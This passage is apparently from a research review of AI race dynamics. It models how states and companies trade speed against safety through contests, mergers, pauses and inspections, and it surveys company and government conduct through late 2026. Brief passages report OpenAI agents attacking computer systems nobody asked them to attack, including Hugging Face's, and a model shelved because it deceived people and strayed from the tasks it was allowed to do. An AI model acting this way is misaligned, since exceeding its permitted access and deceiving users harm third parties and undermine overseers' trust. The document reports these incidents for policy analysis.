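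A follower that is far behind usually waits, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A follower that does not much mind losing also waits. Britain, for example, would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

A follower is dangerous when it is hostile and just capable enough that its inferior technology might work. It expects to lose if it waits, so it gambles on deploying that technology. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful more safely, and the total risk falls. The leader may also take more risks, in order to win before the follower causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate, the follower instead waits while it is behind, and the danger rises when the two are level. Real governments may find it hard to tell whether a rival is a hopeless follower or a desperate one.

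In this model, safer technology can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the leader and the follower both deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is behind. Research that cut the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make disaster more likely overall. At higher enmity, states are already more willing to take the risk, so better safety is more likely to help.

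### A rival six months behind

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the previous section's model of an AI takeoff. The rival starts six months behind the leading country. It advances through its own research and through spillover, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At the start, spillover supplies 81 percent of the rival's progress.

If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows and near the end has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speed, catching up takes (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times as long as the original lead, where *u* is the follower's initial progress from spillover divided by its initial progress from its own research. If *u* is 4, catching up takes almost exactly twice as long as the original lead.

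Gan calculated the 81 percent, which nobody has measured, by working backward from the AI Futures Project's six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time. In the simplified version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent.

The leader can use this time for safety work. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country when the leader slows down in different ways and the follower keeps racing. In the middle column, all danger ends when one country completes the takeoff, for instance because it stops the other. In the last column, the slower country continues until it completes the takeoff too.

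| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Limits the danger in any one month | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |

The last two rules would lower the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent if it were alone, but with a rival racing, they raise the combined risk in the middle column. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, and two countries run very powerful AI at the same time, one with much less safety knowledge. A pause at the start, or a slower pace throughout, avoids most of this problem. If both countries continue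 to the end, the risk is already so high that these two rules add nothing to it.

A foreign rival also limits how far a common domestic rule can slow companies down. If the leader's companies slowed as much as they did under such a rule in the previous section, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. The leader has to spend at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead until it finishes. If it keeps safety research at 5 percent, its best steady pace is to spend 2.5 percent on capability, which leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe even if all danger ends with the first arrival.

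### Why a pause gets harder to keep

When both countries pause for 12 months, the risk falls to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent the leader can achieve alone. But a joint pause can last longer. If it lasts 24 months, the risk falls to 7 percent, again assuming the first arrival ends the danger. A leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead.

However, each government can cheat. Gan assigns a government a score of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly restarts and its rival never responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts too and both score 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because its average score is then no higher than the 2.5 for keeping the pause.

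The pause becomes harder to enforce over time because computing power keeps growing. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it catches the halted leader sooner. Catching up takes 12 months for a program that starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months for one that starts after a year and 5.7 months for one that starts after two, although the gap in capability is the same. Inspectors therefore have less time to find a later program and must search harder to keep the same 32 percent chance of finding it. After 18.9 months, the burden of inspections on each government would outweigh its gain from the pause.

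The agreement could last at least 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it could not start if they cost twice as much. Even at the original cost, it could not start if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement to share the same level of safety research would extend the pause to 25.5 months. A limit on new chips should help even more, because the time to respond shrinks only as computing power grows.

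These dates are illustrative, and Gan points out that no evidence supports the model's values for survival and control. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In the model's numbers, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still finish first. Racing may also be too dangerous to be a believable threat. At an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, a government that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting, and the rival would know it. On those figures, an agreement works only from about the sixth month, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until the tenth.

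### States and companies as contestants

Enmity can be much greater between governments than between companies. A state that loses a race may lose its independence, while a company that loses may lose its investors' money, and states can also use force against each other. But a race usually involves fewer governments than companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, five teams with moderate enmity can be more dangerous than two with full enmity, so greater enmity alone does not make a race between two states more dangerous than one among several companies.

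Governments can raise far more money than companies through taxes and borrowing, and they do not go bankrupt when a rival has a better product. Stafford and colleagues found it difficult to name any case in which research spending alone became too much for a state, though building weapons and maintaining armies often strained public finances. A race between states is therefore unlikely to end because the money runs out. But a government that will still exist after a setback can also be patient, as Jervis observed of states that are hard to conquer, while a company that loses its customers may survive only a year or two.

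A catastrophe would kill a government's own citizens, so a government has reason to take more of the danger into account than a company that considers only its profits. This reduces the hazard externality but does not eliminate it, because about four-fifths of the world's people live outside China and the United States. Citizens also want other things from their governments, and Jervis expected states with pressing needs at home to compete less in arms, unless a powerful arms industry pushed them to compete more.

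Governments can sign treaties, whereas companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so each side must gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one such bargain, in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small.

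Such bargains depend on governments controlling how fast AI develops. Abraham and colleagues assume this control in their game, where each country's companies follow national priorities. A government whose companies set their own pace would have to gain that control before it could credibly promise a rival that it would slow down.

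## What merging a country's companies does to a race, in theory

A government could gain that control by merging its companies into one national project. This would leave fewer contestants, but a government might want the prize more than a company does. A simple economic model lets us compare the two effects.

In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, no contestant recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A company that contributes a quarter of the total effort has a one-in-four chance of winning. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* surveys models of this kind for research, lawsuits, elections, wars and sport.

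Effort here means whatever a contestant gives up to finish sooner, such as money, computing power or time for safety work. The model doesn't include accidents, so it measures how hard contestants race but not how dangerous the race is.

### Six companies or two national projects

Suppose *n* identical contestants compete for a prize worth *V*. One of them spends *x*, and the others together spend *Y*. Its expected profit is

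*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Another unit of effort raises its chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², so it adds effort until *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Because the contestants are identical, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Total effort, *nx*, is therefore

(*n* − 1)/*n* × *V*.

If six companies, three in each of two countries, compete for a prize of 120, they spend five sixths of it in total, or 100, which is about 16.7 each. If both countries merge their companies, the two resulting national projects spend half the prize in total, or 60.

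Effort falls because a company that tries harder raises its chance of winning partly at the expense of the other two companies in its own country. In this example, two fifths of its gain comes from them. A merged project has no domestic rivals to take from, so total effort falls by the same two fifths.

This reduction disappears if each state values the prize at 200 rather than 120, because the two projects then spend 100 again. The break-even ratio of the states' valuation to the companies' is therefore 5/3. For *n* companies it is 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is always below 2. So two states that value the prize at least twice as much as companies do will spend more than the companies did, however many companies there were.

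Total effort also depends on how strongly effort affects the outcome. Economists often model this by raising each contestant's effort to a power *r* before calculating the shares, so a higher *r* makes effort more decisive. This multiplies total effort by *r*, as long as no contestant expects to lose money, but merging the companies in both countries still cuts it by two fifths.

At *r* = 2, however, two national projects spend the entire 120. Separate companies could not have spent more in total, because some would have expected a loss and dropped out, so merging them does not reduce spending. If *r* is above 2 for every contestant, *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no stable set of efforts exists, meaning that at least one contestant could always do better by changing its effort. National projects are therefore least likely to calm a race in which a small lead decides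 the winner.

### Total effort and the largest project

When both countries merge their companies, each country's total effort falls from 50 to 30, but all of it goes into one project. The largest project in the world is then nearly twice the size of the largest company before the mergers. A larger project is worthwhile because the other side puts in less effort, so each unit of effort gains a larger share of the total.

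Whether this makes AI arrive sooner depends on how research works. If progress comes from many separate attempts, as in Loury's patent race, fewer and smaller attempts delay AI, but if it comes from concentrating chips and staff in one place, the largest project matters more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company has to quadruple its research computing power to double its pace. By that rule, a project whose computing power grows from 16.7 to 30 works about 34 percent faster.

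That paper finds that fewer companies race more slowly, but this finding does not cover mergers that pool computing power, because each company in the paper keeps the same amount when others disappear. Three companies that each spend half their computing power on capability complete the takeoff in 18 months. A project that pooled all their chips and still spent half on capability would need only about 12.5 months, according to the paper's formula for arrival dates.

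The merged project would be slower than the separate companies only if it cut that share from one half to less than one sixth. A project with no rival would probably cut it much further, but one with a rival abroad might not.

A merger that put one country well ahead could have the opposite effect. In the pattern of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, whichever side is behind always races, while the leader moves a certain distance ahead of safety and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. The leading country might therefore be able to pause, though its rival would keep racing.

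### When only one country merges

If only the home country merges its companies, four contestants remain. They spend 90 in total, or 22.5 each. The home country now has one of four equal chances instead of three of six, so its chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Its expected profit falls from 10 to 7.5, while the combined expected profit of the other country's companies, which have not merged, rises from 10 to 22.5.

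Economists call a similar result in ordinary markets the merger paradox. In a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce, a merged firm produces less to keep prices up. Its rivals then produce more and take much of the benefit. *The Merger-Paradox* (Fan and Wolfstetter, 2014) describes such mergers as generally unprofitable unless most firms take part. *Resolving the Merger Paradox* (Milenković, 2025) puts the threshold at more than 80 percent of firms in the market.

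In the example with six contestants, the threshold is lower. A merger of four companies breaks even, and a merger of five is profitable. So a country that hosts at least four of the six loses no expected profit by merging them, although its chance of winning still falls.

Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, likewise found that such mergers can be profitable, depending on the number of contestants, how decisive effort is, and what the contest looks like afterward. *Merger and collusion in contests*, a 2001 working paper, examines whether firms that cooperate should keep all their competing products or drop some. A government that took over three AI companies would face the same choice about their laboratories.

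If *r* is one half, doubling a laboratory's effort improves its odds by only about 40 percent. The home country's companies then expect a combined profit of 35 before the merger. If the government keeps all three laboratories running under one management, it expects 35.7, and its chance of winning falls only to 42 percent. If it closes two of them, it expects 18.8, because extra effort in one laboratory brings diminishing returns and three modest attempts are better than one large one.

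With *r* back at 1, the table shows what each country expects to gain, with the home country's figure first.

| | Other country keeps its companies separate | Other country merges them |
|---|---|---|
| Home keeps its companies separate | 10, 10 | 22.5, 7.5 |
| Home merges them | 7.5, 22.5 | 30, 30 |

Neither country wants to merge its companies first, but each wants to if the other does. Once both have merged, neither gains by splitting its project up again, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty is reaching that point, because the government that merges first has to trust the other to follow.

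### Subsidies for a national champion

A government that merges its companies when its rival does not can also restore its country's chance of winning with a subsidy. If it pays 40 percent of its project's costs, the project behaves as if the prize were worth 200 and spends 50 instead of 22.5. The country's chance of winning returns to 1/2. The subsidy is worth paying because the country expects to gain 10 instead of 7.5, even after counting the subsidy as a cost. But total effort also returns to 100.

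| | Total effort | Largest project | Home country's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies | 100 | 16.7 | 1/2 |
| Both countries merge | 60 | 30 | 1/2 |
| Both merge and value the prize at 200 | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Home merges alone | 90 | 22.5 | 1/4 |
| Home merges alone and pays 40% of costs | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |

The subsidy works because the government commits to it before the contest begins. Without that commitment, the project's promise to spend 50 would not be believable, because the project would do better to spend 22.5 once the others had chosen how much to spend. Foreign companies that know about the subsidy spend 16.7 each instead of 22.5.

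Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, applied this reasoning to governments that subsidize their firms' research. In their model, governments move first, which lets them change what their firms can credibly threaten. Each government has a reason to use subsidies to win a larger share of a profitable industry, but the countries are jointly worse off when all of them do. Rivalry between states can therefore speed up a commercial race even if the governments want only profits for their own firms.

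In the Tullock example, a government gains from a subsidy when its own companies have merged and the foreign ones have not, because the merger removes competition at home while the foreign companies keep competing. Neither government gains when both countries' companies have merged, or when all six companies are separate. In the latter case, competition at home already makes the companies spend as much as their government would want.

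### Contests inside contests

The analysis so far assumes that all contestants compete directly with one another. In practice, there may be two contests, one between countries and one among the companies in each country. *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (Wärneryd, 1997) found that people put less total effort into fighting over resources under a hierarchical federal system than under a single central government.

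This can happen with the six companies. Suppose the three in each country first contribute to a joint national bid for the prize, and those in the winning country then compete with each other for it. In that second contest, the three put in a total effort of 80, which leaves each with an expected gain of 13.3. Each company therefore treats the prize in the first contest as worth only 13.3, and would rather leave the bid to the other two in its country. The two national bids add up to 6.7, so total effort across both contests is 86.7, compared with 100 when all six compete directly.

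The saving comes from companies relying on one another to bid. If governments set the bids for all their companies, they compete for the 40 left over after the domestic contest and spend 20 on it, which brings total effort back to 100.

Now suppose both countries merge their companies. This removes the domestic contest and the 80 of effort that went into it. But the winning country now keeps the whole 120, so the two countries put 60 into competing with each other, up from 6.7 in the companies' joint bids. If the international contest is the more dangerous one, because states can use sabotage or force, the world could be worse off even though total effort has fallen by almost a third.

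Münster and Staal (2011), in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, found a different link between the two contests. In their model, groups first decide how much to spend on fighting each other. Each member then divides what is left between producing things and fighting fellow members for a larger share. If a lot is left, members waste it fighting each other. So each group spends at least enough on fighting outsiders that its members have no reason to fight each other.

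Suppose there are two groups of three members each, output is proportional to work, and fighting effort is equally decisive within groups and between them (0.5 on the model's scale). Each group then spends half its resources on fighting the other. If members had nothing to gain from fighting within their own group, each group would spend only a third of its resources on fighting the other.

The threat of conflict at home therefore increases conflict abroad. A merger that really ended the internal rivalry would help reduce the external one, but a merger that left three management teams fighting over chips and promotions could intensify it, because an outside opponent would help hold the project together. Münster and Staal show that this can happen without leaders deceiving anyone, since every member knows all the facts and still prefers the external fight.

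Their model describes groups that fight over each other's output, so it is only a loose parallel to AI research. It does show that a project under common ownership can still be divided internally, and that these divisions can affect how it behaves toward foreign rivals.

### What the public owner wants

The calculations so far treat a national project as a larger company that weighs its chance of winning against its costs. A state may have other aims, some of which make it slower than a company and some faster.

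In the patent race from the earlier section, two firms compete for an invention worth $18 million. As rivals, they spend $2.1 million each, and the invention takes about three and a half years on average. Suppose the state takes over one of them and tells it to maximize the two firms' combined profit.

The public firm cuts its spending to $0.7 million, because it no longer gains by taking the patent from the other firm. The private firm raises its spending only slightly, to $2.2 million. The invention now takes 4.3 years on average, and the firms' combined profit rises from $9.2 million to $9.7 million. That increase recovers more than half of the profit lost to the rivalry, although the state owns only one of the firms.

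This restraint depends on what the state counts as a benefit:

- If the public gains from the invention as well, the state has a reason to hurry. Once the invention is worth more than about $44 million to society, the public firm spends more than a private firm would.
- If the other firm is foreign and the state counts only national gains, the foreign firm's profit no longer matters to it. The public firm then has the same incentives as a private one.

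In the contest among six companies, if one of the three home companies were told to maximize the combined profit of all three, it would stop competing. Total spending would fall from 100 to 96, and the home country's chance of winning would fall from 1/2 to 2/5. A public firm can therefore slow a domestic race, but if there are rivals abroad, it does so partly by competing less against them.

A state might also care mainly about winning, and put in as much effort as it can without expecting a loss. In a Tullock contest, contestants expect to break even when their total effort equals the prize, so two national projects with this aim would raise their combined effort to 120. For the same prize, that is twice the effort of two profit-seeking projects and more than that of the six companies.

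If one state's project has lower costs, it can drive out its rival by pushing total effort past the rival's break-even point. But if the technology is so difficult that even a lone project may fail, the remaining state would keep spending up to its own limit to improve its chances, even after its rival has quit.

Buying shares might not, by itself, change the race. A government that buys 40 percent of every company receives 40 percent of the prize and bears 40 percent of the costs. If managers still maximize profit, each company spends 16.7, as before.

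If both countries tax the prize at 40 percent, with no deduction for research costs, each company competes for 72 instead of 120, and total effort falls to 60. Total effort falls by the same amount if each country merges its companies, but the largest project then grows to 30, whereas under the tax it shrinks to 10. If only one country imposes the tax, its companies drop out, and the other country's three companies spend a total of 80 competing with each other.

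### When public ownership calms a race

In these models, the effect of public ownership depends mostly on whether other countries follow, how much states want the prize, and what makes research faster:

- It leaves the race as it was if the state takes shares in companies that go on competing for profit.
- It dampens the race if both countries merge their companies and value the prize less than 5/3 as much as the six companies did, provided that effort does not decide the outcome too sharply. One country can achieve some of this alone, but it lowers its own chance of winning, and also its expected profit unless it hosts at least four of the six companies. A merger also shrinks the hazard externality, because the merged project bears the danger that its parts used to impose on one another.
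- It moves the race from companies to states if the states' higher value for the prize roughly cancels the effect of having fewer contestants, or if a country that has merged alone subsidizes its project back to its former chance of winning.
- It intensifies the race if states value the prize more than that, or spend whatever they can to win. It can also do so while total effort falls, if the national projects pool their computing power and the largest project sets the pace.

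## Evidence from AI companies: whose moves they answer

The models of mergers assume that companies are rivals. Emails, release dates and safety policies often show which rival a real AI company was responding to, but they don't show what the company would have done without a rival.

### Companies founded to counter other companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing advanced AI. Altman therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. The two helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public during Musk's lawsuit against the company.

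Google owned DeepMind, then probably the strongest AI laboratory in the world, and OpenAI's founders mentioned it often in their emails. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay. In February 2018 Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, though he thought even this gave it only a small chance of becoming a "counterweight to Google."

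Fear of Google also helps explain why Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. A month before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that Google's lead in training models had made him "very, very worried." The email came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

These emails are better evidence than public statements because they were written to persuade colleagues, not voters or regulators. But the two sides in Musk's lawsuit chose much of what the public has seen. China also rarely comes up in the emails, though that may only be because no Chinese company was near the frontier at the time.

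Later founders reacted to OpenAI in much the same way. Transformer reports that the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Both times, the founders distrusted an existing company and started a competitor. In most of the models described earlier, an additional competitor makes a race more dangerous.

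### Releases that answer a rival

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only a limited number of people try it. In December, Google's managers told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation, but by the end of the month they had declared a "code red."

In January The New York Times described an internal Google plan to show more than 20 AI products that year, approve them faster and "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, one day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology.

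Google's technology was nearly the same before and after ChatGPT's release, so its change of pace was mostly a response to OpenAI. Some of that response may not have been racing, because ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and a company without competitors might have released one after learning this. Google's greater willingness to take risks is harder to explain without a competitor.

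In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that the safety team had to fit its main tests into one week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red of his own, and OpenAI put off advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT.

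American companies also respond to Chinese ones. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases." Such reactions should become more common as the gap between the best American and Chinese models closes. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months.

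### Rivalry among Chinese companies

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not on sale in mainland China, so Chinese companies compete almost entirely with one another for customers at home. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a new model at a very low price. Within about two weeks ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main model, by its own account, 99 percent below the industry's usual rate, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97 percent, and Baidu made two models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that he had not intended to start a price war and had set prices according to costs.

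The contest for users has since become more expensive. Before the Lunar New Year in 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) for gifts and discounts to attract people to its AI app, and Tencent set aside 1 billion yuan.

A price war shows that companies are competing for customers, but not that they are developing AI faster. Release dates are better evidence of that. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China was on holiday. The release came nine days after DeepSeek's R1, and Alibaba claimed that its model outperformed an earlier DeepSeek model.

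China, like the United States, has several companies in the AI race. If the American companies merged, they would still face several Chinese companies with their own reasons to hurry, unless Beijing restrained or merged those companies too.

### Safety rules with exceptions for competitors

Companies also put their rivals into their written safety policies. OpenAI's charter of 2018 promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. More recent policies allow a company to lower its own standards when a less careful competitor moves ahead:

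- The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then admit the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that this will not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.
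- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework warns that its measures may protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

Anthropic justified its exception by arguing that once someone else had created the danger, its own contribution would be small. The RAND game between two countries makes the same assumption. This is reasonable when one unsafe model is enough to create the whole danger, for example by making instructions for a weapon available to anyone. It is much less reasonable for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system adds another chance for something to go wrong.

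In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is the clearest case of a company citing its rivals as the reason for relaxing a safety rule. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

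These exceptions apply to developers generally, so a release by either DeepSeek or Google could trigger them. They don't depend on what a government does.

### What the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this paid for data centers and chips. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives their plans for 2026:

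| | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |

That totals as much as $740 billion, 80 percent more than in 2025. The companies would spend some of it even without a race, because customers already pay for AI and the companies expect them to pay for more. But executives also say they fear being late. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in 2024 that spending too little was a far greater risk than spending too much, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same in 2025. A company with no rivals could build more slowly and wait to see how much its customers wanted.

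Large spending commitments make it harder for AI companies to slow down later. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In a November securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing, and for that it needs models at least as good as its competitors'.

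### The companies ask to slow down

In September 2026 the leading companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons, neither of which involves China. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

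Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
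3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and work out how to check that they comply.

The first two steps address rivalry among companies, and the third addresses China. China also limits the second step, because Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated," because Amodei does not explain which capabilities matter or how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

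Amodei's limit also leaves very little time. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but his second step would provide far less than that if the American lead is only two to three months, as Asia Society estimates. Even if a follower needs twice as long as the original lead to catch up, as in Gan's model, the companies gain six months at most. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

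Other companies responded almost at once. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take the first step. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

The models of company rivalry would predict this if each company wanted to slow down but did not want to be the only one. It is weak evidence, though, because endorsing an essay doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. The definite promises were about giving evaluators access, and nobody had yet agreed to limit the speed of AI development.

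### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems.
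- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding." It does not limit the pace of AI development, and it sets no penalties. No Chinese company signed, but the main American developers all did, so audits should not put any of them at much of a disadvantage against the others.

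The administration still favored speed after the accord. On the day it was signed, Trump repeated his support for building data centers rapidly, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while White House adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

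OpenAI spent that day presenting new products meant to act more independently. Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions." It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### Restraint by single companies

The day before the signing, Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

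Here a leading company gave up a release although its competitors had not given up theirs, so some safety concerns can outweigh rivalry. But a model that deceives its users is also a poor product, and after the summer's incidents OpenAI could have lost customers or faced new regulation if it had another failure. OpenAI also released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap was short.

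On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

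The AI Futures Project modeled the training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and the delay does not bind its competitors. The estimate supports what Amodei and Altman said in September, that one company can do little about the overall pace. It is also consistent with Gan's finding that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule.

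Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again names both kinds of rival and admits that Anthropic speeds up the whole field when it leads. He also rejects stopping or pausing AI altogether. A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. So Amodei will slow Anthropic by weeks because of the danger, wants laws to slow its American competitors further, and would support a full stop only if China took part.

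OpenAI addressed its proposal to other developers. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only when they can show adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

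Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. A limit based on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error. A common rule needs a measure that all the companies accept, but any measure will suit some training methods better than others.

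### When a rival is a convenient explanation

Companies often describe their rivals differently depending on what they are asking for. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The paper was about keeping American computing power out of Chinese hands, so it presented China as the rival. When Amodei asked for rules that would bind every American developer, he put much more of the blame on commercial competition.

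Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but points out that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would gain from a law that made others adopt the tests it already runs. Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent unless the government requires their presence, as it does in banking. Anthropic's later decisions answer part of this criticism, because delaying a model costs money. But a company that is ahead can bear a short delay more easily than one that is behind.

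There is also reason to doubt that companies resist safety rules because of China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power and estimates that the usual safety demands would change the contest by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that is right, a company that opposes such rules must be worried about something else, such as its costs or its position at home. The estimate does not cover a limit on the speed of AI development, which could use up the American lead much faster.

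Cases in which the two motives conflict are more informative but rare. One came in September 2025, when Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world. Amodei later said this had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue, which suggests that Anthropic's concern about China is more than a sales pitch. But some of those customers could have used Claude's answers to train competing models, so even this decision protected Anthropic from commercial rivals.

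## Evidence from governments: what the United States and China are racing for

Governments' plans, budgets and trade rules are evidence of their aims, but officials write many of these documents partly to win support. A 1980s race to build intelligent computers shows how much such documents can differ from what officials believe.

### The Fifth Generation race

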